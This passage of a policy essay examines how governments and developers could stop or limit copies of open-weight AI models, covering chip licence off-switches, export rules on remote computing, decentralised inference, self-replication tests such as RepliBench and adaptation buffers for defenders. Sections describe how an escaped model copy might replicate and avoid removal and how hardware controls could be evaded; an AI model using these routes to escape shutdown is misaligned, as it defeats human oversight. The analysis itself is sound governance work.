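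A staged release, such as Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3, limits access and gives the developer time. It works as a safeguard only if the developer is willing to stop the release. A company that has promised to publish on a fixed date, as Moonshot did with K3, will face pressure to go ahead whatever the tests find. Its willingness to stop would be more credible if the company stated in advance which test results would make it keep the weights private.

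CFG also points out the main difficulty with leaving these decisions to companies, which is that one developer can publish what another considers too dangerous. Its example is from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek openly released an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is rough, because general benchmarks don't measure how well a model helps with weapons. But a cautious developer achieves little if a competitor publishes a model with the same dangerous ability a month later.

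Common standards would address this if the governments of the main developers adopted them and accepted that some models might never qualify for open release. CFG acknowledges this possibility, and that most of the world might then have no access to those models.

### Where users go when a model is restricted

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises the serious objection that such restrictions move use into settings that nobody supervises. People who can't get a model through an official channel may turn to a leaked copy, an older download or a foreign model with fewer safeguards. The developer can then no longer monitor them, and the restriction may leave everyone less safe.

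Two releases in 2026 fit this pattern. According to Lawfare, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence the day after the US order against Anthropic, and advertised it as a model any business could download and use regardless of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither organisation could have built its model in response to the order, so the releases are better evidence that alternatives were available than that the order caused people to switch.

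Alternatives are plentiful. Xinhua cites Hugging Face data in which Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over a year. Just Security warns that if the United States shut down its open-weight development, governments, universities and small companies around the world would build on Chinese models. Most can't afford to train their own models, and many can't afford to depend entirely on closed ones.

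The objection applies most clearly to restrictions on hosted models. A customer who replaced Fable 5 in June with a downloaded model moved from a supervised setting to an unsupervised one. A restriction on publishing weights can have the opposite effect. If Alibaba offers its new flagship only as a service, it can see users' requests and close their accounts. China's draft encourages this to some extent, because it does not require export licences for hosted services.

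Some users would still choose another open-weight model over a hosted one, particularly those who need privacy or want to avoid supervision. If that model is about as capable as the restricted one, the restriction mainly inconveniences people. But if the restricted model has a dangerous ability that no public model has, a would-be attacker has to wait until another developer publishes a model with that ability. Open-weight models are perhaps six months behind closed ones, so the delay might be short, but software companies could use it to fix vulnerabilities before attackers had the same tools.

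This favours restrictions based on particular abilities rather than on a model's size or its developer's nationality. A model with two trillion weights may be no more dangerous than one that people have already downloaded, while a smaller model may be the first to offer serious help with a weapon. Just Security, which opposes export controls on open-source models, also recommends deciding how to release each model based on an assessment of its risks.

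A restriction also works better if other countries adopt a similar one. An American ban on publishing models with strong offensive cyber abilities would accomplish little if Chinese companies kept publishing them. China's proposed ban on exporting malicious-code technology suggests that its government worries about some of the same abilities, and Moonshot and Tencent have already reduced them in new models. If developers in both countries stopped publishing models with these abilities, users would have fewer sources for them, though earlier models would still be available.

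## Off-switches in chips and data centres

A downloaded model still needs hardware to run on. Anyone who can switch off the processor could stop a private copy without the developer's help, whether or not the model accepted shutdown. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed a way to do this in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Every high-performance chip for data centres would contain a security module, a protected component that checks whether the chip's software is up to date and its operating licence is valid. If either check failed, the module would block the chip. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licences periodically.

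### How a chip checks its licence

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a more detailed design for future chips. Instead of one security module, each chip has thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. Every block goes through the same steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the block does not work.
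2. The block generates a nonce, a random number meant to be used only once.
3. The chip's owner collects the nonces and sends them to whoever issues the licences.
4. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for each nonce with a secret key.
5. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops until a new licence arrives.

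Petrie calls this a dead man's switch, because the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. An operator can defeat a developer's shutdown notice by blocking it, but blocking messages to one of these chips will soon make it stop working.

The nonce prevents owners from reusing old licences. Petrie considers a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, where every block receives two licences a day for five years. That comes to about 3.65 trillion licences (Petrie's own total is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10^26.

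The large number of blocks is meant to protect against physical tampering, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the parts of the chip that the blocks control. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

Because the allowance counts operations, not hours, a chip may take a while to stop. A licence that lasts a day at full speed would last ten days at a tenth of the speed. The issuer would also have to limit how many licences it granted in advance, since the allowances add up. Petrie suggests making licences last for days so that a network failure doesn't disable chips whose owners have done nothing wrong, but a chip whose owner was causing harm could also keep running for that long.

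### What exists so far

Many of the parts are already used for other purposes. CNAS points out that iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised applications, and that some companies sell hardware with operating licences. Nvidia's AI chips contained cryptographic modules by January 2024, according to a Wired article excerpted on CNAS's website. The article also reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the company Mithril Security demonstrated how an Intel processor's security module could restrict unauthorised use of an AI model. Like the other schemes with keys tied to a single model, this one doesn't control what else the processor runs.

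Manufacturers don't usually design these modules to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in hand. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate protection. Chips with that protection might then take another four years to become widespread.

A weaker version could arrive sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes adding licences by updating firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. It estimates that existing chips with certain fairly common security features could support this within a year. But in September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described the CNAS licence as a proposal and repeated CNAS's warning that existing versions of the technology need hardening.

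An ordinary chip licence applies to everything the chip runs. To stop one downloaded model, the issuer would have to find out which chips were running it and refuse to renew their licences, which would also stop all other work on those chips. If the issuer didn't know where the copies were, it would have to let every licence expire to be sure of stopping all the copies on licensed chips.

More flexible hardware might avoid this. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed adding "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" to AI chips. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain that a separate processor on the device would provide verifiable information about what the AI chip has done and will do. They mainly have in mind international agreements in which each country wants proof that the others are complying. In principle, such a processor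 might let a chip run anything except a prohibited model. But it would need a way to recognise that model, and a list of prohibited files would miss every derivative, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

### Who holds the keys

Petrie leaves open who should decide on licences, but mentions national regulators and groups of countries bound by an agreement. A government that controlled the licences could do to private copies what the US government did to Anthropic's hosted models in June 2026. A hospital that had downloaded a model to avoid being cut off would again depend on a distant authority, which is a serious drawback.

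CNAS responds to the related worry that governments would use the chips for surveillance. It argues that the mechanisms need no secret monitoring or back doors, because a chip's owner can prove particular facts about a computation without revealing the data. This reasonably answers privacy concerns, but it doesn't stop an issuer from refusing a licence for bad reasons. In December, CNAS (2024) acknowledged that hardware mechanisms can be undesirable as well as desirable. Its example of a desirable one is the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones and laptops, which protects the customer's security and privacy, whereas an operating licence can be used against the customer.

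Requiring several parties to sign each licence would help, but rules that make false licences harder to issue can also make it easier to shut chips down unfairly. If three of five parties must sign, a thief needs three keys to issue licences, and a chip stops only if at least three parties refuse to sign. If all five must sign, a thief needs all five keys, but any one party can stop every chip by refusing.

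The keys would also attract attackers. Anyone who stole enough of them could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed them all could permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places, storing the keys in specialised hardware, and using separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft affects only one batch. These precautions are sensible, but a country whose hospitals and power companies relied on such chips would still be taking a new risk.

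### How much hardware a model needs

CNAS would put licences mainly on specialised data-centre chips. It suggests that limited mechanisms on consumer graphics cards might be useful if governments later restrict their export. How much memory a model needs would therefore largely determine whether a licence affects it.

A model with 1.05 trillion weights, the reported size of Mistral Large 4, takes up 1.05 terabytes at one byte per weight. Holding it in fast memory would take at least 14 processors with 80 GB each, which requires expensive servers. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 8 GB and can run on a good home computer.

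People can compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, which usually lowers its quality. At half a byte per weight, the larger model shrinks to 525 GB and needs seven processors. Moonshot published Kimi K3 already compressed to roughly this level, with a 1.56-terabyte download that averages about 0.56 bytes per weight.

| Model | Size at one byte per weight | 80 GB processors | Size at half a byte per weight | 80 GB processors |
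|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 8 GB | 1 | 4 GB | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 GB | 2 | 58 GB | 1 |
| 1.05 trillion weights | 1,050 GB | 14 | 525 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 GB | 35 | 1,400 GB | 18 |

These counts cover only the weights. A running model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so the real numbers are higher, though processors with more memory would reduce them.

Licences on data-centre chips could therefore affect most people who run the largest models, but not people who run small models at home. Compression can make a large model small enough to run without those chips. At a quarter of a byte per weight, the 1.05-trillion-weight model would take up about 263 GB, which would fit in the memory of a powerful desktop workstation, though it would probably run slowly and give worse answers.

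Running even the largest models takes few chips compared with the numbers these schemes are meant to control. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret project with about $1 billion. But someone who unlocked only 14 processors could run the 1.05-trillion-parameter model. The design therefore seems better suited to preventing a secret training run or a large unauthorised service than to stopping a single copy, which is a major weakness when one copy is enough to cause harm.

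Chips already sold are another gap. If sales stayed level and every chip lasted five years, two-fifths of the chips in use would have the new circuits after two years, and all of them after five. Growing sales would speed this up, but people who wanted to avoid the scheme could buy old chips. A firmware update could add licences to some older chips. Exporters could install it before shipping, but private owners would have to install it themselves and have little reason to do so.

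Some chips would also stay outside the scheme. CNAS notes that a few allied countries make up the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only those countries would need to coordinate. However, a platform using Huawei's chips can already run K3, and Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to accept licences from a foreign regulator. China could run its own scheme with its own keys, but other governments would then need its cooperation to stop a copy running on those chips.

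### Running one model on many small computers

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that publishing a model's weights does not immediately let everyone use it on a large scale. That still takes specialised hardware, which is usually in large data centres and costs more than most people can afford. Governments can therefore intervene through the hardware even when the weights are public.

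Decentralised computing could weaken this form of control. In decentralised training, many people contribute computers and no central organisation coordinates them. The computers normally have to exchange large amounts of data, but recent methods reduce this by a factor of up to 500. By 2025, start-ups had used such methods to train models with about 10 billion weights on processors on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. These models did worse on standard tests than others of similar size, and none of the training systems was fully decentralised.

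Kryś and colleagues are more worried about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers coordinate directly. If one computer drops out, the others can reorganise and carry on. Such a network might also run a finished model, and it would not be obvious who was responsible for it or where a government could stop it. Developers were already working on running models this way, known as decentralised inference, in 2025.

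A rough calculation suggests that a network of home computers would run a large model slowly. If each computer has 16 GB of memory available, it takes at least 33 of them to hold the 525 GB version of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model. If each token passes through all of them in turn and each step takes 50 milliseconds, one token takes about 1.65 seconds, and a 500-token answer takes almost 14 minutes. Few businesses would tolerate this, but an operator who wanted to avoid data centres might. Fewer computers with more memory, or faster connections between them, would reduce the delay.

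At its peak, the scientific project Folding@Home pooled about 280,000 graphics processors from volunteers, although Kryś and colleagues caution that AI involves very different computation. They still expect large companies to lead, because the new methods change how people can use computing power without reducing how much they need. Data centres are therefore a useful place for controls for now, particularly on services with many users.

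### The US rule on overseas computing

Governments can also control computing power by law, without waiting for new chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim US Commerce Department rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. It mainly targets Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries because US rules stop them from buying the chips directly.

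Suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to a data centre that they know will provide a large amount of computing to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* puts at roughly 750 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, so a company can't avoid the threshold by using several connected sites.

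The rule can affect someone running a downloaded model. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to control computing power for the "training or running" of advanced models, and the licence requirement depends on the customer and the amount of computing, regardless of the model. If a Chinese company rented 1,000 H100s in a third country to run Kimi K3, the data centre would need a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers elsewhere who train or provide models for companies from the restricted countries.

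But most private copies fall outside it. A European business running K3 for its own purposes isn't a restricted customer. A Chinese company could also run many instances while staying below the threshold. K3's published file needs at least 20 processors with 80 GB each, so 750 H100s have enough memory for about 37 instances.

The bureau can't stop a chip remotely, so the rule isn't an off-switch either. The bureau relies on data centres to obey, and warns those that don't of future export restrictions. But unlike a new hardware design, a legal rule can apply to chips already sold. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if the data centre changes how it uses them. Data centres that were already providing this much computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027,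 to get a licence.

Suppliers also have to ask who a data centre's customers are and who owns them, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Better records could help a government find the host of an instance it wants to stop, but they wouldn't show which model each customer was running.

The same rule formally ended the export control on model weights from the Biden administration's abandoned framework. That control covered only closed models, so removing it doesn't affect weights that are already public.

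The bureau may face a challenge over its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity. The bureau had also supported a bill that would have given it that authority, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

If the rule survives, it may do more to delay future open-weight models than to restrict existing ones. People familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The same report also attributes part of Moonshot's delays to American companies' efforts to stop distillation.

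### A copy that nobody operates

So far, every copy has had an operator who could stop it or receive an order to stop it. A copy could also end up running without an operator, because it escaped or because someone deliberately released it. To keep running, it would have to find computers, install itself on them and avoid removal.

RepliBench, which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, measures the abilities an AI model would need to replicate itself. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of a protected system, installing copies on other machines and keeping them running. The researchers used controlled environments and often tested one step at a time. With ten attempts at each task, the best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 on the hardest version of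 each group. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that these models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that they were improving quickly.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. It still considered a real attempt unlikely to succeed. A model can pass most of the separate steps and still fail when it has to combine them while people try to stop it. The tests also measure what a model can do when researchers ask it to, not what it would do unprompted.

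These results are too old to settle what the models of late 2026 can do. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July, which suggests that models can now break into other computers outside the laboratory. But OpenAI hosted those models and could still shut them down, so the incident did not show that a copy could survive on its own.

Large models would spread less easily. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a 1.05-terabyte model takes 2 hours and 20 minutes to transfer, and few of the computers it could reach would be able to run it. An 8-gigabyte model takes about a minute and could run on many home computers, but it is much less capable. Compression and better small models would weaken this protection over time.

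The owner of a computer can remove an unwanted copy of an AI system after noticing it, and some companies are building tools to help. Axios reports that OpenAI is developing an emergency procedure in which staff must pause an agent's activity unless they identify an alarm as false within 30 minutes. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs. Such tools help a company control agents on its own systems, but they can't remove a copy from someone else's computer.

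Chip licences would help only in some cases. If a copy took over chips whose owner had stopped renewing the licences, the copy would soon stop running. But if it were hidden on a legitimate company's servers, the company would probably keep renewing the licences without knowing the copy was there. To stop it, the issuer would have to identify those servers first or shut down many innocent users too. Home computers would not need licences.

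*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, considers what governments could do if a rogue AI had already spread around the world and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. It assesses three options that a country could, in principle, use alone and at short notice: disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and deploying a specialised AI against the rogue one. It finds that all three have a mixed chance of success and a significant risk of collateral damage.

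An internet shutdown could interrupt communication between copies, but it would not erase stored weights or stop copies running on offline computers. Any surviving copy could start spreading again when the internet came back. The shutdown would also disrupt the services people needed to deal with the emergency. Refusing to renew chip licences could be much less destructive, but only if governments and manufacturers had put the licensed chips in place years earlier.

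## Preparing for copies that cannot be stopped

If nobody can stop every copy of a dangerous model, people can still make it harder for those copies to do damage. They can repair software that a copy might attack, stockpile protective equipment before an epidemic, or give a hospital backup power. These measures don't need the cooperation of the developer or whoever runs the copy, but they take time, so most of the work has to happen before a model with the dangerous ability is available to download.

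### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time available to prepare. The buffer starts when the most advanced models show what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when models with the same ability are widely available.

Toner's argument depends on how quickly a given ability gets cheaper. Training the best model costs more every year, but matching an older model costs less. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A government can track the most advanced models by watching a few companies with enormous data centres. But to stop anyone from obtaining a model with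 a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to scrutinise anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it.

Toner concludes that restricting such an ability indefinitely would be both invasive and ineffective, but she supports restrictions that give people time to prepare. Developers can extend that time by publishing weights later. Researchers can help preparation start earlier by forecasting dangerous abilities, for instance by testing how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Safeguards inside the weights might also add some time if attackers need a while to undo them. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation actually want a delay of a year or two, so their disagreement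 with her is mostly about emphasis. A delay does little good if nobody uses it to prepare.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for measures that reduce the harm from AI without changing which abilities exist or who has them. They group these measures by when they take effect. Their running example is a criminal who tries to steal an arms manufacturer's secrets by using a model to write spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to particular people.

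Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the state could make punishment more likely. Defence makes the attempt fail. The manufacturer could train its staff to recognise such emails and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, each time with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the damage once the criminal has the files. If the manufacturer has planted false documents on its servers, these may mislead a foreign government that buys the stolen material.

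The same division applies to an attack on a power grid. Countries can agree to prosecute each other's hackers, defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws first, and hospitals can keep backup power for when both fail.

Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about the merits of particular measures, and Toner, who is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, describes her list as a sketch. Neither shows that a full programme could be completed in the time available. Adaptation also needs the cooperation of a great many people. Every hospital and water company would have to prepare, much as a recall would require every operator to stop. Those organisations at least have a reason to agree, because an attack would harm them, but many lack the money or staff.

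### How long the buffer lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the day's best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. They counted the time since that date as the day's lag, then averaged the daily lags.

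The average lag depends on what counts as catching up. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. This standard is generous, and when they required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

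Open-weight models may be more than six months behind closed ones. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the index can't include them.

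The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models with that of older closed ones. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. It then looked for closed models with similar scores and measured the lag as the difference in release dates. It also tested the models on longer simulated attacks on company networks.

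| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. It treats the network attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than these figures. Epoch AI's figure is more likely to be too low. The two estimates measure different abilities, but four to seven months seems a reasonable working range for the lag in mid-2026.

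Other measurements fall within or near this range. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of long hacking tasks on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved some of these tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3, released in July, has now solved some too.

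An average can still mislead a defender worried about one ability. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's coding agent at detecting one common kind of flaw. But the technology chief of Semgrep, which ran the test, said no open-weight model was close to Anthropic's Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks. UK AISI also warns that its figures don't predict when open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

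By November the gap between restricted and downloadable models looked small on at least one test. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, the evaluation company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks. An OpenAI model available only to approved customers achieved about 81 per cent of the objectives, and a downloadable DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent. The gap was wider in the harder of two scenarios, where the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21. An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for the OpenAI model, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with DeepSeek.

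Hardware limits give defenders some extra time against poorly equipped attackers. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag, but adds that the estimate compares models running as hosted services. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server was 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor was 23 points below. Someone with one processor therefore has to wait longer for a given ability, unless they rent more processors.

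### How much a sector can repair in that time

Suppose a closed model reveals a new class of software flaw in 10,000 hospital systems. The hospitals start repairs at once and each month fix 20 per cent of the systems that are still vulnerable, a rate assumed for illustration. After t months, 10,000 × 0.8^t systems remain vulnerable. If an open-weight model that can exploit the flaw appears after four months, 4,096 systems are still vulnerable, compared with about 2,097 if it appears after seven months.

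| Assumed share of vulnerable systems repaired each month | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,561 | 4,783 |
| 20% | 4,096 | 2,097 |
| 40% | 1,296 | 280 |

In this example, doubling the repair rate from 20 to 40 per cent does more than lengthening the lag from four months to seven. Both are worth doing, but defenders control only the repair rate. Starting repairs late also leaves more systems exposed. If the software's makers need two months to write a fix, a four-month lag leaves two months to install it, and with a 20 per cent repair rate, 6,400 systems are still exposed when the lag ends.

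The last systems to be repaired are the main difficulty. If operators repair 20 per cent of the remaining systems each month, it takes 21 months to get below 1 per cent, which is three times the longer lag. The last systems are also unlikely to be a random selection. They may be old equipment that is hard to update, or belong to small hospitals without security staff. How much this matters depends on the attack. After four months of repairs, a criminal who wants ransom payments has far fewer targets, but someone who wants to shut down a particular hospital can still attack it if its systems haven't been repaired.

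Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an attempt to use such a buffer. In April 2026 the company gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws before others had a similar model. It expected many other companies to have one within six to twelve months. A post included in Mediafax's story summarises a study of 13 large American companies in the project. The number of flaws they disclosed rose by about 120 per cent relative to 267 Chinese technology firms, which had no access, but by only about 40 per cent relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms. Early access seems to help defenders find flaws, but the estimated benefit depends heavily on the comparison group. Anthropic also chose the participants, and disclosing a flaw is only the first step in the repairs in the example.

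### Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model

Defenders can use downloaded models too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face investigated with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 running on its own machines.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a smaller role for GLM-5.2 than some press coverage does. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) both say GLM-5.2 helped detect the attack. According to Hugging Face, the attack was flagged by an automated system that sorts security alerts using a language model, which the company does not name. The company used GLM-5.2 afterwards to work out what the attackers had done, and does not credit it with stopping them. The countermeasures it lists are closing the flaws the attackers had used, rebuilding the affected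 machines and replacing stolen credentials.

The attackers had left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the investigators needed a timeline, a list of compromised credentials and a way to separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading hosted models, but the work required submitting large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company says the analysis took hours with GLM-5.2 instead of the usual days. The stolen credentials in the log also never left its own systems.

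This is good evidence that a defender can benefit from a copy that no provider can restrict. However, it is one case, and Hugging Face has an interest in the reputation of open-weight models because its business is distributing them. A hosted provider could avoid the problem by approving security teams in advance, although Hugging Face would still have had to send its data elsewhere. Hugging Face says the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. That may be unrealistic for a small company without suitable hardware.

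The case also doesn't settle whether publishing such models helps defenders more than attackers, since both can download GLM-5.2. Hugging Face had no adaptation buffer. One of the attacking models was more capable than anything OpenAI had released, so outside defenders couldn't have used it to prepare.

### When there is too little time, or none

A buffer can vanish if the leading developer publishes its weights. Attackers and defenders then get the model on the same day, and all 10,000 systems in the example are still exposed. This is plausible. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that, by Mozilla's figures, DeepSeek's R1 had nearly closed the performance gap between open and closed models by February 2025. Closed models later regained a lead, but they may not keep it. If competition leaves no buffer, a staged release or a restriction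 on publishing could create one.

Toner points out that new techniques might also make already-downloaded models much better at hacking, which could end a buffer without any new release.

Defending against biological attacks is harder still, because a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time, while a software company can send one fix to millions of machines. Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. Screening could prevent some attacks, and monitoring could shorten an outbreak, but much of this work would take years.

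Toner thought that the buffer period for one biological danger had already begun, because OpenAI had reported in early 2025 that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. If open-weight models are only months behind in biology as well, which neither Epoch AI nor UK AISI tested, that period has probably ended. Preparation would then no longer precede the danger, but it would still be worthwhile because a stockpile reduces the harm from an outbreak whenever it happens.

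### Reducing harm without correcting the model

Adaptation can partly substitute for a recall because it reduces the damage that surviving copies cause, but it does not correct the copies. After a hospital repairs a security flaw that a model found, the model can still look for another. Defenders have to repeat the work for each new flaw and each new model ability.

This is a smaller drawback when the danger comes from people who misuse a model, since societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools. Toner says her argument does not cover AI systems that escape human control. She is much less confident that people could adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

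Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to loss of control, but mainly to a gradual form in which institutions leave more and more important decisions to AI. They propose limits on automation, human approval for high-stakes decisions, audits, and powers for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from important roles. These measures work through the institution that uses the system. A regulator could make a bank stop relying on a model for its lending decisions. The bank's customers would be safer, but every other copy of the model would behave as before.
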